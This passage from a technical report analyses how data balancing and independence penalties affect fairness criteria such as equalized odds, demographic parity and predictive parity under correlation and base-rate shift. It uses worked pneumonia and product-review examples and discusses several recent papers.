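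- C ⊥ Z | Y, which is equalized odds (Proposition B.5)

All three follow from a factorization like the one in the invariance proof:

Q(C,Y,Z) = P(C|Y) P(Y) P(Z).

The attribute appears only in the last factor, so it is independent of the pair (C,Y). Proposition B.5 is the least informative of the three because it assumes equalized odds on P and concludes that balancing preserves it.

The three criteria usually conflict. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* credits Chouldechova and, separately, Kleinberg and colleagues with proving in 2017 that they are incompatible except in degenerate cases. The obstacle is a difference in base rates. Let π_z = P(Y=1|Z=z) be the base rate of group z, and suppose a yes-or-no classifier satisfies equalized odds, with the same TPR and FPR in both groups. The difference between the groups' positive rates, meaning the shares that the classifier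 flags, is

(π_1 − π_0)(TPR − FPR).

Its positive predictive value, or PPV, is the share of flagged people who really have the label. In odds form,

PPV_z / (1 − PPV_z) = [π_z / (1 − π_z)] × (TPR / FPR).

When the base rates differ, the positive rates can be equal only if the classifier is no better than chance, and the predictive values can be equal only in extreme cases, such as a classifier with no false positives. Joint balancing removes this conflict by giving both groups the same base rate.

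The condition C ⊥ Z | Y is necessary for equalized odds on Q, because P and Q agree within every cell. Demographic parity can sometimes hold without it. Suppose half of each group has pneumonia, and an X-ray sign matches the diagnosis in 90% of women and 60% of men, among both the sick and the healthy. The sign appears in half of each group, so it satisfies demographic parity. But it violates equalized odds, because it appears in 90% of sick women and only 60% of sick men. Its predictive values are also 90% and 60%. Schrouff and colleagues set such coincidences aside as corner cases, although this one requires only that the disease be harder to see in one group.

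Propositions B.1 to B.5 describe the core features C, not a trained model, and Schrouff and colleagues say the propositions do not cover cases where C cannot be accessed directly. A score computed from C alone satisfies all three criteria because C does. An image classifier inherits them only if the lowest-risk classifier on Q depends on the image through C alone (the sufficiency condition) and training gets close to that classifier. A network that still responds to sex after balancing can violate all three criteria on Q, even though the signs of pneumonia satisfy them.

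### The same classifier on the training population

People use classifiers on real populations, where base rates may differ. Makar and D'Amour's Proposition 3 shows that the best risk-invariant classifier then fails demographic parity. The average score in group z is

E[f(X)|Z=z] = Σ_y E[f(X)|Y=y] P(Y=y|Z=z).

If the average score is higher for one label than for the other, and that label is more common in one group, the groups' average scores must differ. Demographic parity therefore holds only on members of the family where Y and Z are independent.

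The worked example with an 80% accurate balanced classifier shows how large the differences can be. Let Z = 1 mean women and Y = 1 mean pneumonia. In the training population, 90% of the women and 10% of the men are sick. The classifier follows the core feature, so it flags 80% of sick patients and 20% of healthy ones in both groups. Its positive rate is

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 for women, and 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26 for men.

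Its positive predictive value is 0.72/0.74 ≈ 0.97 for women and 0.08/0.26 ≈ 0.31 for men.

| P(Z=Y) | Base rate, women / men | TPR, both groups | FPR, both groups | Positive rate, women / men | PPV, women / men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (training) | 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.74 / 0.26 | 0.97 / 0.31 |
| 0.5 (balanced) | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.80 / 0.80 |
| 0.1 (reversed) | 0.1 / 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.26 / 0.74 | 0.31 / 0.97 |

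An audit would find that this classifier meets all three criteria on balanced test data but only equalized odds on the training population.

The scores are also harder to interpret on the training population than on Q. The classifier gives each patient a score of 0.8 or 0.2 as the probability of being sick. Among all patients with a score of 0.8, 80% are sick, whatever the correlation. But in the training population, 69% of women with a score of 0.2 are sick, compared with 31% of men with a score of 0.8. A doctor who treated the highest scores first would treat those men before those women, although the women are more than twice as likely to be sick.

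Forcing demographic parity on the training population has its own drawback. Suppose a classifier used the patient's sex as well as the core feature, and had to flag half of the women and half of the men. The most accurate such classifier would fail to flag about a third of the women who show the sign of pneumonia and would flag about a third of the men who don't show it. It would detect 54% of sick women and 86% of sick men, and its accuracy would be 57%. No classifier using these two features can be more accurate under demographic parity on that population, whatever share of each group it flags.

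### When base rates move

In *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (February 2026), Asiaee and Aryan consider a wider set of changes. As in correlation shift, P(X|Y,Z) stays fixed, but each group's base rate can change freely, so the overall frequency of the label may change too. For example, a disease might become more common in one group while its rate in another stays the same.

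Their Theorem 4.3 states that a classifier satisfying equalized odds still satisfies it after any such change. The true-positive and false-positive rates depend only on the distribution within each label-attribute cell, which has not changed. The result covers classifiers that see the attribute and use a different threshold for each group. The overall error rate can still change, because P(Y) may change. A classifier that misses 30% of sick patients and flags 10% of healthy ones makes errors on 16% of patients when 30% are sick, and on 20% when half are.

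Demographic parity drifts. The positive rate of group z is

π_z TPR_z + (1 − π_z) FPR_z,

a straight line in the base rate with slope TPR_z − FPR_z. The better the classifier separates sick from healthy, the faster its positive rate moves. In simulations with two groups, Asiaee and Aryan found that the gap in equalized odds stayed near 0.03 at every size of shift, while the demographic-parity gap rose from almost nothing to over 0.2.

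Theorem 4.11 shows that a useful classifier can rarely escape this drift. Suppose a classifier satisfies demographic parity both at base rates (π_0, π_1) and at new base rates (π′_0, π′_1). Writing out the equal positive rates in each case and subtracting gives

(π′_0 − π_0)(TPR_0 − FPR_0) = (π′_1 − π_1)(TPR_1 − FPR_1).

A classifier that is no better than chance in either group meets this condition trivially. For any other classifier, the changes in the two groups' base rates must have a fixed ratio. If the classifier also satisfies equalized odds, the two changes must be equal. A remark in the paper suggests that multiplying both base rates by the same factor also meets the condition, but the equations show that this is true only if the groups have equal false-positive rates.

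Correlation shift makes the theorem stricter. If P(Y) and the sizes of the two groups stay fixed, one group's base rate can rise only if the other's falls, so the two sides of the equation have opposite signs for any classifier that beats chance in both groups. Such a classifier can therefore satisfy demographic parity at no more than one correlation.

Predictive parity also drifts, and does so nonlinearly. Theorem 4.13 gives a similar impossibility result for the positive predictive value, and a simple version follows from the odds formula above. If predictive parity holds before the shift, it holds afterwards exactly when the odds of the label have changed by the same factor in both groups, except for classifiers with no true positives or no false positives. Equal TPR/FPR ratios do not preserve predictive parity, although the theorem lists them as a special case. The balanced classifier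 in the table has a ratio of 4 in both groups, and its predictive values are equal on Q but 0.97 and 0.31 on the training population.

One can recalibrate the scores for the new base rates if the attribute is known at the time of use. Asiaee and Aryan's Proposition 5.1 amounts to multiplying each person's odds by the change in the odds of the label in their group. Moving from Q to the training population multiplies a woman's odds of pneumonia by nine and divides a man's by nine. The scores become 0.97 or 0.69 for women and 0.31 or 0.03 for men, which are correct within each group. With a cut-off of 0.5, the recalibrated classifier is right 90% of the time on the training population, but it flags every woman and no man, which undoes what balancing achieved.

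A similar trade-off appears in their experiments with an algorithm that estimates the new base rates from unlabelled data, corrects the scores and then picks group thresholds to restore demographic parity. When the simulated base rates moved from 0.3 and 0.5 to 0.5 and 0.3, the algorithm reduced the demographic-parity gap from 0.106 to 0.020. But accuracy fell from 0.827 to about 0.81, the gap in equalized odds rose from 0.03 to 0.15, and the gap in predictive value rose from 0.14 to 0.23.

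### Fairness as stability under resampling

Taturyan and colleagues (September 2026) connect each group criterion to a kind of resampling under which some overall rate stays constant. For demographic parity, they change the share of each group in the population while leaving everything within the groups alone, including base rates. If r_z is the positive rate in group z and π is now the share of the population with Z = 1, the overall positive rate is

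r_0 + π(r_1 − r_0).

This rate is constant in π if and only if the classifier satisfies demographic parity (their Proposition 2). The largest possible change in the rate equals the demographic-parity gap. In the example's training population, raising the share of women from 50% to 80% would raise the balanced classifier's positive rate from 50% to 64%.

Their result for resampling within a label, mentioned earlier under risk invariance, is the counterpart for error rates. Resampling within the positive label alone gives equal opportunity, a weaker version of equalized odds that requires only equal true-positive rates (Proposition 3). Resampling within both labels gives equalized odds.

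The result for demographic parity is compatible with the drift that Asiaee and Aryan describe, because the result concerns changes in the mix of groups and the drift comes from changes within a group. A classifier that flags 40% of women and 40% of men will flag 40% of any mixture of the two. But if pneumonia becomes more common among the women, it will flag more of them, and demographic parity will fail. Which criterion will be stable for a hospital therefore depends on whether it expects a different mix of patients or a different rate of illness within each group.

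Taturyan and colleagues also point out that a small fairness gap does not determine the positive rate itself. They train classifiers on differently weighted versions of the data and mix the predictions to keep the overall positive rate near a chosen target. When they trained on income data from California and tested on 11 other US states, their method kept the rate closer to the target than the alternatives did. The rate still varied a little between states, which differ in more than their racial composition.

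### FairBalance and the role of weights

*FairBalance* (2021) proposes weights aimed directly at equalized odds, which give positive and negative examples equal total weight within each demographic group. Weights proportional to P(Z=z)/P(Y=y,Z=z) do this without changing group sizes. They equal the joint-balancing weights divided by P(Y=y), so the two methods coincide when the labels are already evenly split. Otherwise the FairBalance weights change P(Y), as equal cells do.

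The paper makes two theoretical claims. The first is that, with an otherwise ordinary training process, equalized odds requires the weighted label frequencies to be the same in every group. The second is that an even split also guarantees a zero "average odds difference", which is

½ [(TPR_1 − TPR_0) + (FPR_1 − FPR_0)].

The first claim is not true of every classifier. If the input in the worked example consisted of the core feature alone, ordinary training on the skewed data would produce a classifier that errs on 20% of examples in every cell. It would satisfy equalized odds without any weights. The claim does hold for an imperfect classifier whose average score in each group equals the group's base rate, as happens for the lowest-risk classifier when the input reveals the group. Let m_1 and m_0 be the average scores for positive and negative examples, which equalized odds makes the same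 in both groups. Then

π_z = π_z m_1 + (1 − π_z) m_0

for each group. Two different base rates can satisfy this equation only if m_1 = 1 and m_0 = 0, which means that the classifier is perfect.

The second claim needs a similar premise. After weighting, half of each group has positive labels, so the classifier's positive rate in group z is (TPR_z + FPR_z)/2. The average odds difference is therefore the difference between the groups' weighted positive rates, and balancing the labels does not by itself make those rates equal. Suppose a sign of pneumonia appears in 90% of sick women and 30% of healthy women, but in 70% of sick men and 10% of healthy men. The most accurate yes-or-no classifier on the weighted data predicts pneumonia in both groups exactly when the sign is present, and its average odds difference is 0.2. The guarantee holds for average scores if the classifier can tell women from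 men, since both averages are then 0.5.

The average odds difference can be zero even when equalized odds is badly violated. With the sign that is right for 90% of women and 60% of men, the true-positive rate is 30 points higher for women and the false-positive rate is 30 points lower, so the two differences cancel. Cell weights can't change how visible the disease is in each group, so a guarantee of equalized odds needs some assumption about the features. The conditions used for joint balancing are enough. If C ⊥ Z | Y, and the classifier trained on the weighted data depends on the input only through C, then equalized odds holds. On eight real-world datasets, *FairBalance* reports significantly better equalized odds with little or no loss of utility. Those results support the weights as a practical method, but they don't guarantee equalized odds without an assumption about the features.

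### Adding an independence penalty

Another way to pursue these criteria is to penalize dependence on the attribute during training. The penalty applies to a representation W, the features that the model computes from its input before making a prediction. A common choice is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which measures the distance between the distributions of W in the two groups.

Schrouff and colleagues ask which criteria hold on Q if the model trains on balanced data and the penalty works perfectly. They consider a conditional penalty, which compares the groups separately for each label, and a marginal penalty, which compares them overall.

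| Independence enforced on Q | Demographic parity | Predictive parity | Equalized odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| W ⊥ Z given Y | Yes (C.2) | Yes (C.3) | Yes (C.4) |
| W ⊥ Z | Yes (C.5) | Not guaranteed (C.6) | Not guaranteed (C.7) |

The conditional penalty secures all three because balancing has already made Y and Z independent. Together the two independences give

Q(Z|Y,W) = Q(Z|Y) = Q(Z),

so the attribute is independent of the label and the representation jointly. Schrouff and colleagues state the result for representations of the core features, but this proof works for any W. It therefore applies to an actual network if the penalty reaches zero, whereas Propositions B.1 to B.5 do not. It says nothing about accuracy, since a constant W also satisfies every criterion.

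A classifier that satisfies equalized odds on Q also satisfies it on P, because the two distributions are the same within each cell. The conditional penalty would also ensure equalized odds on the original data without balancing. Balancing adds demographic parity and predictive parity, but only on Q.

Schrouff and colleagues give a counterexample for the marginal penalty using three independent fair coins. Let the representation W be 1 if the first and second coins match, the label Y be 1 if the first and third match, and the attribute Z be 1 if the second and third match, with each variable 0 otherwise. Any two of these variables are independent, so the data are balanced and W satisfies demographic parity. But any two also determine the third. If W = 1, the first two coins are the same, so Y and Z are equal, and if W = 0, Y and Z differ. Predictive parity therefore fails because Y determines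 Z among examples with the same W, and equalized odds fails because W determines Z among examples with the same Y.

In this example W is also independent of Y, so it is useless for prediction. A classifier trained on it would give everyone a score of 0.5, which satisfies all three criteria. But the failure can also occur with a useful feature. The sign that is right for 90% of women and 60% of men passes the marginal test on balanced data, yet a classifier that follows it violates both predictive parity and equalized odds.

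Makar and D'Amour nevertheless recommend the marginal penalty on weighted data in some cases. On their graph, the best risk-invariant classifier satisfies the marginal condition on Q, so the penalty narrows the search without excluding that classifier. The conditional penalty has to split each small batch of training examples by label before comparing the groups, so each comparison uses fewer examples and the estimates are noisier. The weighted marginal penalty avoids the split, but it becomes unstable when a few examples have very large weights. To choose between them, Makar and D'Amour suggest measuring the conditional penalty on both training and validation data. If the two values differ widely, the weighted marginal penalty may be better.

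## How the conditions change with the assumed shift and the direction of causation

The proofs for joint balancing assume that only P(Z|Y) changes between training and use. A hospital may instead face an epidemic, a different mix of patients or a new X-ray machine, and a classifier's risk may stay constant under one of these changes but not another. Schrouff and colleagues acknowledge that assuming a different shift would probably lead to different conditions. The direction of causation also matters, because the same event can leave P(X|Y,Z) unchanged in an anti-causal task but change it in a causal one.

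### What moves and what stays fixed

| Shift | What moves | What stays fixed | What constant risk requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation shift | Z given Y | Y; X given Y and Z | For each label, equal cell risks at every value of Z |
| Labels and correlation | Y and Z jointly | X given Y and Z | Equal risk in all label-attribute cells |
| Mix of groups | Z | X and Y given Z | Equal overall risk in all attribute groups |
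| Appearance | X given Y and Z | Y and Z jointly | An average of the cell risks that survives the change in X |
| One causal mechanism | How one variable responds to its causes | All other mechanisms | Depends on the graph and the mechanism |

Take again a classifier that flags 10% of healthy patients and misses 30% of sick ones, among women and men alike. Its error rate is

0.1 P(Y=0) + 0.3 P(Y=1) = 0.1 + 0.2 P(Y=1).

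The classifier's risk is constant under correlation shift, but it can lie anywhere between 0.1 and 0.3 if P(Y) also changes. Makar and D'Amour note that their definition could be extended to this case by requiring the reweighted risk to be constant. For example, if each label always gets half the weight, the classifier's reweighted risk is 0.2 on every population in the family.

A change in P(Y) can also affect what the scores mean, depending on the direction of causation. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) point out in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* that P(X|Y) is stable in an anti-causal task, and that every prediction depends on P(Y) through Bayes' rule. In a causal task, P(Y|X) can stay the same while the distribution of inputs changes, so the scores may need no correction.

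When only the mix of groups changes, equal error rates within each label (equalized odds) do not guarantee a constant overall error rate. Suppose 20% of one group and 60% of the other are sick, and a classifier misses 30% of sick patients and wrongly flags 10% of healthy ones in both groups. It then errs on 14% of the first group and 22% of the second, so its overall error rate moves between those figures as the mix changes. Lowering the second group's error to 14% without changing its false-positive rate would require missing only 17% of its sick patients, which would violate equalized odds and make the risk vary under correlation shift. A classifier can have constant error under both shifts only if the groups have the same base rate or its false-positive and false-negative rates are equal.

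If P(X|Y,Z) itself changes, no weighting of the old examples can make them match the new ones. For example, a new X-ray machine might make pneumonia harder to see in every patient. Balancing can still help if the change affects only non-core features. If a classifier had learned not to use a marker in the corner of the image, its predictions would stay the same when a new machine printed a different marker.

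### Resampling toward the expected correlation

The Pearson correlation ρ, which Roh and colleagues use to define correlation shift, can change in several rows of the table. Their Lemma 2 relates ρ to the difference between the groups' base rates,

c = P(Y=1|Z=1) − P(Y=1|Z=0).

If P(Y) and P(Z) stay fixed, ρ is proportional to c. They use c to choose new training proportions, and the target is the correlation expected in deployment, not independence. The method has four steps:

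- Collect some pairs of label and attribute from the deployment population and estimate c, or a range for it.
- Find the cell proportions that are closest to the training proportions in squared distance and have c within that range. P(Y=1) and P(Z=1) may each move by up to a set amount, which was 0.1 in the main experiments.
- Resample the training data to those proportions.
- Train with an existing algorithm that enforces a fairness criterion.

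Because P(Y) can change, the resampled distribution may fall outside the correlation-shift family. The method also does not model changes in the distribution of X, and Roh and colleagues expect it to work best when that distribution stays the same.

They compared this procedure with Kamiran and Calders's reweighing, which aims for independence. In the test data, c was half its training value, and the fairness algorithms enforced demographic parity. The table gives the largest difference between a group's positive rate and the overall positive rate, first on synthetic data and then on COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending.

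| Fairness algorithm | Original data | Reweighed to independence | Resampled to the test correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness constraints | 0.038 / 0.050 | 0.079 / 0.068 | 0.034 / 0.037 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 0.032 / 0.054 | 0.087 / 0.092 | 0.017 / 0.045 |
| FairBatch | 0.048 / 0.038 | 0.055 / 0.094 | 0.003 / 0.027 |

Reweighing to independence gave a larger gap than using the original data in all six comparisons, though some of the COMPAS differences are small relative to the variation between runs. This fits the earlier finding that a useful classifier can satisfy demographic parity at no more than one correlation. An algorithm that equalizes positive rates on Q does so for a population on which the classifier will not be used.

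The method needs an estimate of the future correlation, but the estimate can be rough. Roh and colleagues trained on income data from the 1990s and tested on data from the 2010s. Using 1,000 samples of the newer data, they estimated c at 0.140, close to its true value of 0.147. In a synthetic test where the true correlation was 60% of the training value, resampling improved fairness only when the specified correlation was above 30% of the training value.

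Balancing to independence is instead meant to protect against a correlation that nobody can predict. The earlier anti-causal example, with a core feature that is right 80% of the time, shows that this protection means a higher loss when a forecast of the correlation is right. Suppose the attribute agrees with the label 90% of the time in training and someone expects 70% in deployment. By this report's calculations, a classifier trained on data resampled to 70% has a logistic loss of 0.46 if the forecast is right, compared with 0.50 for the balanced classifier. If the correlation reverses, so that attribute and label agree only 10% of the time, the resampled classifier's loss is 0.72 and the balanced classifier's is still 0.50. Resampling to the forecast gives the lower loss whenever the true agreement is above about 60%.

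### A causal task worked through

The same change in one causal mechanism has different effects in anti-causal and causal tasks. Suppose a common cause U affects both the label Y and the attribute Z, and only the mechanism from U to Z changes. In the anti-causal graph, Y and Z together produce the input X, so P(X|Y,Z) and P(Y) stay the same and the change is an ordinary correlation shift. In a causal task, the change is not an ordinary correlation shift, as a small example shows. None of the papers gives this example, and all its figures were calculated for this report.

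The example puts numbers on the earlier case of book buyers, who write more positive reviews and click "helpful" more readily. Let C = 1 if the text is informative, U = 1 if the product is a book, Z = 1 if the review is positive and Y = 1 if readers find it helpful. C and U are independent fair coins, and

P(Y=1|C,U) = 0.1 + 0.4C + 0.4U.

In the training data, all book reviews are positive and all other reviews are negative, so Z = U. The classifier's input reveals both C and Z, but the features aren't labeled as one or the other. Half of all reviews are helpful, but the share is 70% among positive reviews and 30% among negative ones.

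As before, informativeness and sentiment are independent over all reviews but not within a label, because Y is a collider.

| Cell | P(Y,Z) | Share informative | Joint-balancing weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful, positive | 0.35 | 64.3% | 0.71 |
| Helpful, negative | 0.15 | 83.3% | 1.67 |
| Unhelpful, positive | 0.15 | 16.7% | 1.67 |
| Unhelpful, negative | 0.35 | 35.7% | 0.71 |

Joint balancing gives extra weight to helpful negative reviews, which are mostly informative, and to unhelpful positive reviews, which mostly are not. It makes the label independent of the sentiment, but it creates a link between the sentiment and the informativeness of the text. Schrouff and colleagues give the general formula:

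Q(C|Z) = Σ_y P(C|Z,y) P(y).

Before balancing, the same sum has P(y|Z) in place of P(y), and the chance that C = 1 for positive reviews is 0.7 × 0.643 + 0.3 × 0.167 = 0.5. On the balanced distribution Q, the chance is 0.5 × 0.643 + 0.5 × 0.167 = 0.405 for positive reviews and 0.595 for negative reviews.

The attribute also remains useful for prediction on Q. Balancing multiplies the odds of the label in each group by a constant:

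odds_Q(Y=1|C,Z) = odds_P(Y=1|C,Z) × odds_P(Y=1) / odds_P(Y=1|Z).

| Review | Chance of Y=1 in P | Chance of Y=1 in Q |
|---|---|---|
| Informative, positive | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Informative, negative | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Uninformative, positive | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Uninformative, negative | 0.10 | 0.21 |

Balancing has greatly reduced the influence of sentiment without removing it. The lowest-risk classifier on Q still gives an informative review a score of 0.79 if it is positive and 0.70 if it is negative.

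Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, propose a condition that detects this problem. They study the correlation-shift family, with every attribute value possible at every label, and call Q the nuisance-randomized distribution. They look for a representation r(X) that satisfies the condition Y ⊥ Z | r(X) on Q. If it does, the best predictor from r(X) on Q does at least as well on every member of the family as a predictor that ignores the input. The core feature C fails the condition here, even though Y and Z are independent on Q and C has no causal connection with Z.

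### The verdict depends on the shift family

With a cut-off of 0.5, the balanced classifier predicts "helpful" exactly when the review is informative. Whether this rule, "predict C", is risk-invariant depends on the assumed shift.

Suppose first that only the mechanism from U to Z changes. For example, book reviewers might become more critical while readers vote as before. The joint distribution of C, U and Y is then unchanged, so the rule errs on 30% of reviews regardless of how sentiment relates to the product.

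Under correlation shift, P(X|Y,Z) stays fixed while P(Z|Y) varies. The rule errs on 35.7% of reviews whose sentiment agrees with the label (helpful positive and unhelpful negative) and on 16.7% of the others. Its error rate therefore ranges from 0.167 when sentiment never agrees with the label to 0.357 when it always does, and is 0.262 on Q. The two families contain the same training distribution but describe different changes from it. In the first, helpful negative reviews become less informative on average as sentiment loses its link with the product. In the second, each cell keeps its present share of informative reviews while the sizes of the cells change.

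A different rule is invariant under correlation shift. It follows C, except that it labels a random 16% of uninformative positive reviews helpful and a random 16% of informative negative reviews unhelpful. This rule detects 70% of helpful reviews and mislabels 30% of unhelpful ones, whether the reviews are positive or negative, so its error rate is 0.30 throughout the correlation-shift family. No rule has a lower worst-case error in that family, because even the best classifier on the training distribution misclassifies 30% of reviews. But the rule uses sentiment, and its error rate can rise to 0.364 when the mechanism from U to Z changes.

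| Classifier | Measure | Only the mechanism from U to Z changes | Only P(Z) given Y changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Logistic loss | 0.51 to 0.95 | 0.32 to 0.96 |
| Joint balancing | Logistic loss | 0.57 to 0.67 | 0.56 to 0.58 |
| Score of 0.7 or 0.3, from C alone | Logistic loss | 0.61 | 0.50 to 0.66 |
| "Predict C" | Error rate | 0.30 | 0.167 to 0.357 |
| Adjusted rule | Error rate | 0.30 to 0.364 | 0.30 |

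Schrouff and colleagues' summary table marks joint balancing as "risk-invariant" but not "optimal" for a causal task with a purely spurious correlation. In this example, whether that entry is true depends on the shift family and the loss. For the error rate, the balanced classifier is risk-invariant when only the mechanism from U to Z changes, and no classifier with constant error does better. Under correlation shift, it is neither risk-invariant nor minimax. For the logistic loss, it is not exactly invariant under either change, although its loss varies by only about 0.02 under correlation shift.

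The word "optimal" is ambiguous in the same way. If sentiment became pure noise, the lowest possible logistic loss would be 0.61, achieved by scoring informative reviews 0.7 and the rest 0.3. The balanced classifier's loss would be 0.62, because it has learned the probabilities of Q, a distribution that no change in how U affects Z can produce.

The entry rests on an experiment with Amazon reviews. The proofs don't cover it, because causal tasks of this kind violate the condition C ⊥ Z | Y. Schrouff and colleagues built the attribute by mixing an unobserved variable U with independent noise, with a parameter λ setting the strength of the mixture. Varying λ changes the mechanism from U to Z, so the experiment is evidence about mechanism changes, whereas the paper's formal results assume that P(X|Y,Z) stays fixed.

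Other mechanisms could also change. Grunenwald and colleagues distinguish three changes that can alter a correlation caused by U. They study invariant risk minimization, a method that trains on several environments and looks for features for which the same classifier is best in all of them.

- The mechanism from U to Z changes. The causes of Y act on it as before, so a stable predictor can exist.
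- The mechanism from U to Y changes. The relation between Y and its causes is no longer the same, and the method loses its justification.
- U becomes more or less common. Both mechanisms stay intact, but since nobody observes U, the best prediction from the observed features can change.

The last case can look harmless because a classifier's risk may not change. In the review example, suppose the share of books rises from 50% to 90% and nothing else changes. The chance of being helpful then rises from 70% to 86% for an informative review and from 30% to 46% for an uninformative one. "Predict C" still errs on exactly 30% of reviews because the example is symmetric, but scores of 0.7 and 0.3 are now wrong for both kinds of review.

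### Selection instead of a common cause

Balancing can work on a causal task if the correlation comes from how someone selected the data rather than from a common cause. Suppose an informative review has a 70% chance of being helpful, an uninformative one has a 30% chance, and sentiment is an independent coin flip. A website then discards most reviews whose sentiment and helpfulness disagree, so that the two agree in 70% of the reviews it keeps.

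This dataset has the same relations between C and Y and between Y and Z as the confounded one. But selection depended only on Y and Z, so it did not change the share of informative reviews within any cell. That share is 70% for helpful reviews and 30% for unhelpful ones, whatever their sentiment. The conditions of Corollary 4.3 hold, and "predict C" is wrong on 30% of the reviews in each cell. Joint balancing reverses the selection, and the balanced classifier is risk-invariant under correlation shift, as it would be in an anti-causal task.

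The two datasets differ only in the relation between C and Z. Half of the positive reviews are informative with a common cause, compared with 58% with selection. An analyst can check which structure applies if the data include a column for informativeness, but otherwise has to know how the data were collected, because the text, votes and sentiment alone don't settle it.

### Balancing does not delete an arrow

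Let G be the causal graph behind the data, containing an unwanted path between Y and Z, and let G⁰ be the same graph without that path. Schrouff and colleagues show in their Proposition 5.1 that the balanced distribution Q need not factorize according to G⁰, so the balanced data can contain dependences that G⁰ rules out. Balancing is therefore not always equivalent to removing the unwanted path and leaving the rest of the graph in place, although people often think of it that way.

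The review example is one such case. Without the common cause, the graph would consist of the arrow C → Y and an isolated Z, so C would be independent of Z, and an informative review would have a 70% chance of being helpful whatever its sentiment. Neither independence holds on Q. In a simulation with a similar structure, Schrouff and colleagues found no sign of dependence between Y and Z after resampling (p = 0.34), but clear dependence between the core feature and Z (p < 0.0001).

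Their proof also covers graphs in which Z affects Y through the input, with or without a common cause. Makar and D'Amour mention a task of this type, in which a sensitive attribute affects environmental risk factors, which affect blood pressure and so the risk of heart disease. To see what balancing does to such a task, suppose that 80% of one group and 20% of another have high blood pressure, and that in both groups 90% of people with high blood pressure and 10% of the rest develop the disease.

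The groups' base rates of disease are 74% and 26%. After joint balancing, a person with high blood pressure has a 76% chance of disease in the first group and a 96% chance in the second. Cancelling the difference in base rates has introduced a difference in risk between people with the same blood pressure in different groups. A classifier that could infer the group from the input would learn this new difference.

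Schrouff and colleagues offer a fourth, anti-causal example, but it does not show a mismatch. In that graph Y affects X directly, Z affects X through an intermediate variable W, and a common cause links Y and Z. They observe that X still depends on Z after balancing. The graph without the common cause allows that dependence, however, because the path from Z through W to X remains. Balancing gives

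Q(X,W,Y,Z) = P(X|Y,W) P(W|Z) P(Y) P(Z),

which is exactly the factorization that the reduced graph implies. This agrees with their own statement that the picture of a deleted arrow is correct for the simple anti-causal graph. The other examples are enough to prove the proposition.

### Which independence penalty suits which data

The same mismatch is why balancing and an independence penalty can work against each other. Veitch and colleagues showed that the right penalty depends on the direction of causation. A classifier whose predictions would stay the same if only the attribute changed satisfies f(X) ⊥ Z | Y in an anti-causal task, but f(X) ⊥ Z in a causal task with a common cause. Penalizing violations of the right independence should therefore make the classifier rely less on the attribute without making it discard any core features.

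These recommendations apply to the training distribution P. Balancing changes which independences hold between the core features and the attribute:

| Source of the correlation | C ⊥ Z in P | C ⊥ Z given Y, in P and Q | C ⊥ Z in Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-causal, common cause | No | Yes | Yes |
| Causal, common cause | Yes | No | No |
| Causal, selection on Y and Z | No | Yes | Yes |

A "no" means the independence generally fails, so a penalty enforcing it would discourage the classifier from using C. The conditional penalty suits an anti-causal task both before and after balancing. Schrouff and colleagues conclude that, for the simple anti-causal graph, balancing is unnecessary in theory if the penalty works, but does no harm.

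In a causal task with a common cause, the only suitable choice is the marginal penalty on unbalanced data. The damage from applying it to Q can be severe. In the review example, let f(1) and f(0) be the scores that a classifier gives to informative and uninformative reviews. Its average score at a given sentiment is

f(0) + Q(C=1|Z) [f(1) − f(0)].

If a classifier f used only C, its average scores on Q for positive and negative reviews could be equal only if f(1) = f(0), because Q(C=1|Z) is 0.405 for positive reviews and 0.595 for negative ones. It would therefore have to give every review the same score. On P, C is independent of Z, so the averages would be equal for any f, and the same penalty would not restrict how the classifier uses C.

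A classifier that can also detect sentiment can satisfy the penalty on Q by using sentiment to offset the difference in informativeness. The adjusted rule does this, and labels half of the reviews helpful at each sentiment. The penalty then makes the classifier depend on the attribute it was meant to ignore. This is why Schrouff and colleagues recommend the penalty without prior balancing for such tasks, and their experiments with Amazon reviews are consistent with this.

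The direction of causation also determines which fairness criterion agrees with robustness. It is equalized odds in anti-causal tasks and demographic parity in the review example, at least when only the mechanism from U to Z changes. In that example, "Predict C" satisfies demographic parity because it labels half of the positive and half of the negative reviews helpful, but it violates equalized odds because it misses 36% of helpful positive reviews and 17% of helpful negative ones. Makar and D'Amour accordingly limit their case for equalized odds to anti-causal tasks.

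*Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) compares the two independences without assuming a causal graph. Its Proposition 4 extends the earlier results on fairness drift from predictions to internal representations. When base rates change within groups and P(X|Y,Z) stays the same, independence of Z given Y still holds, but overall independence generally does not. This result also depends on the assumption about P(X|Y,Z). In the review example, however, C remains independent of Z overall when the mechanism from U to Z changes.

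They also point out a cost of the marginal independence on a given population. If e₀ and e₁ are the error rates in two groups with base rates π₀ and π₁, any classifier that satisfies demographic parity has

e₀ + e₁ ≥ |π₀ − π₁|.

With base rates of 90% and 10%, the two error rates must add up to at least 80 percentage points, even if the input reveals the label perfectly.

Parikh and colleagues measured these effects in practice by training models on five tabular datasets and on chest X-rays. They found that most well-known methods did not remove the information about the attribute as intended, so for the tabular data they used one that did. On Adult, a census dataset for predicting income, the marginal penalty reduced the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.79 and increased the equalized-odds gap from 0.28 to 0.40. The conditional penalty reduced the AUROC only to 0.86 and narrowed the gap to 0.08. On a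 Dutch census dataset, the marginal penalty reduced the AUROC from 0.90 to 0.71, while the conditional penalty reduced it only to 0.89. On a dataset about crime in US communities, however, both penalties increased the equalized-odds gap from 0.20 to 0.28.

Parikh and colleagues describe another problem with the conditional penalty. If sick patients in one group tend to have more severe disease than sick patients in another, a representation that is independent of the group given the diagnosis must treat patients of different severity as if they were alike. Severity is a legitimate predictor, but its distribution varies with the group even among patients with the same diagnosis. The same is true of informativeness in the review example, which differs between positive and negative reviews even among helpful ones.

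## Counterexamples: balanced data and a classifier that still uses the attribute

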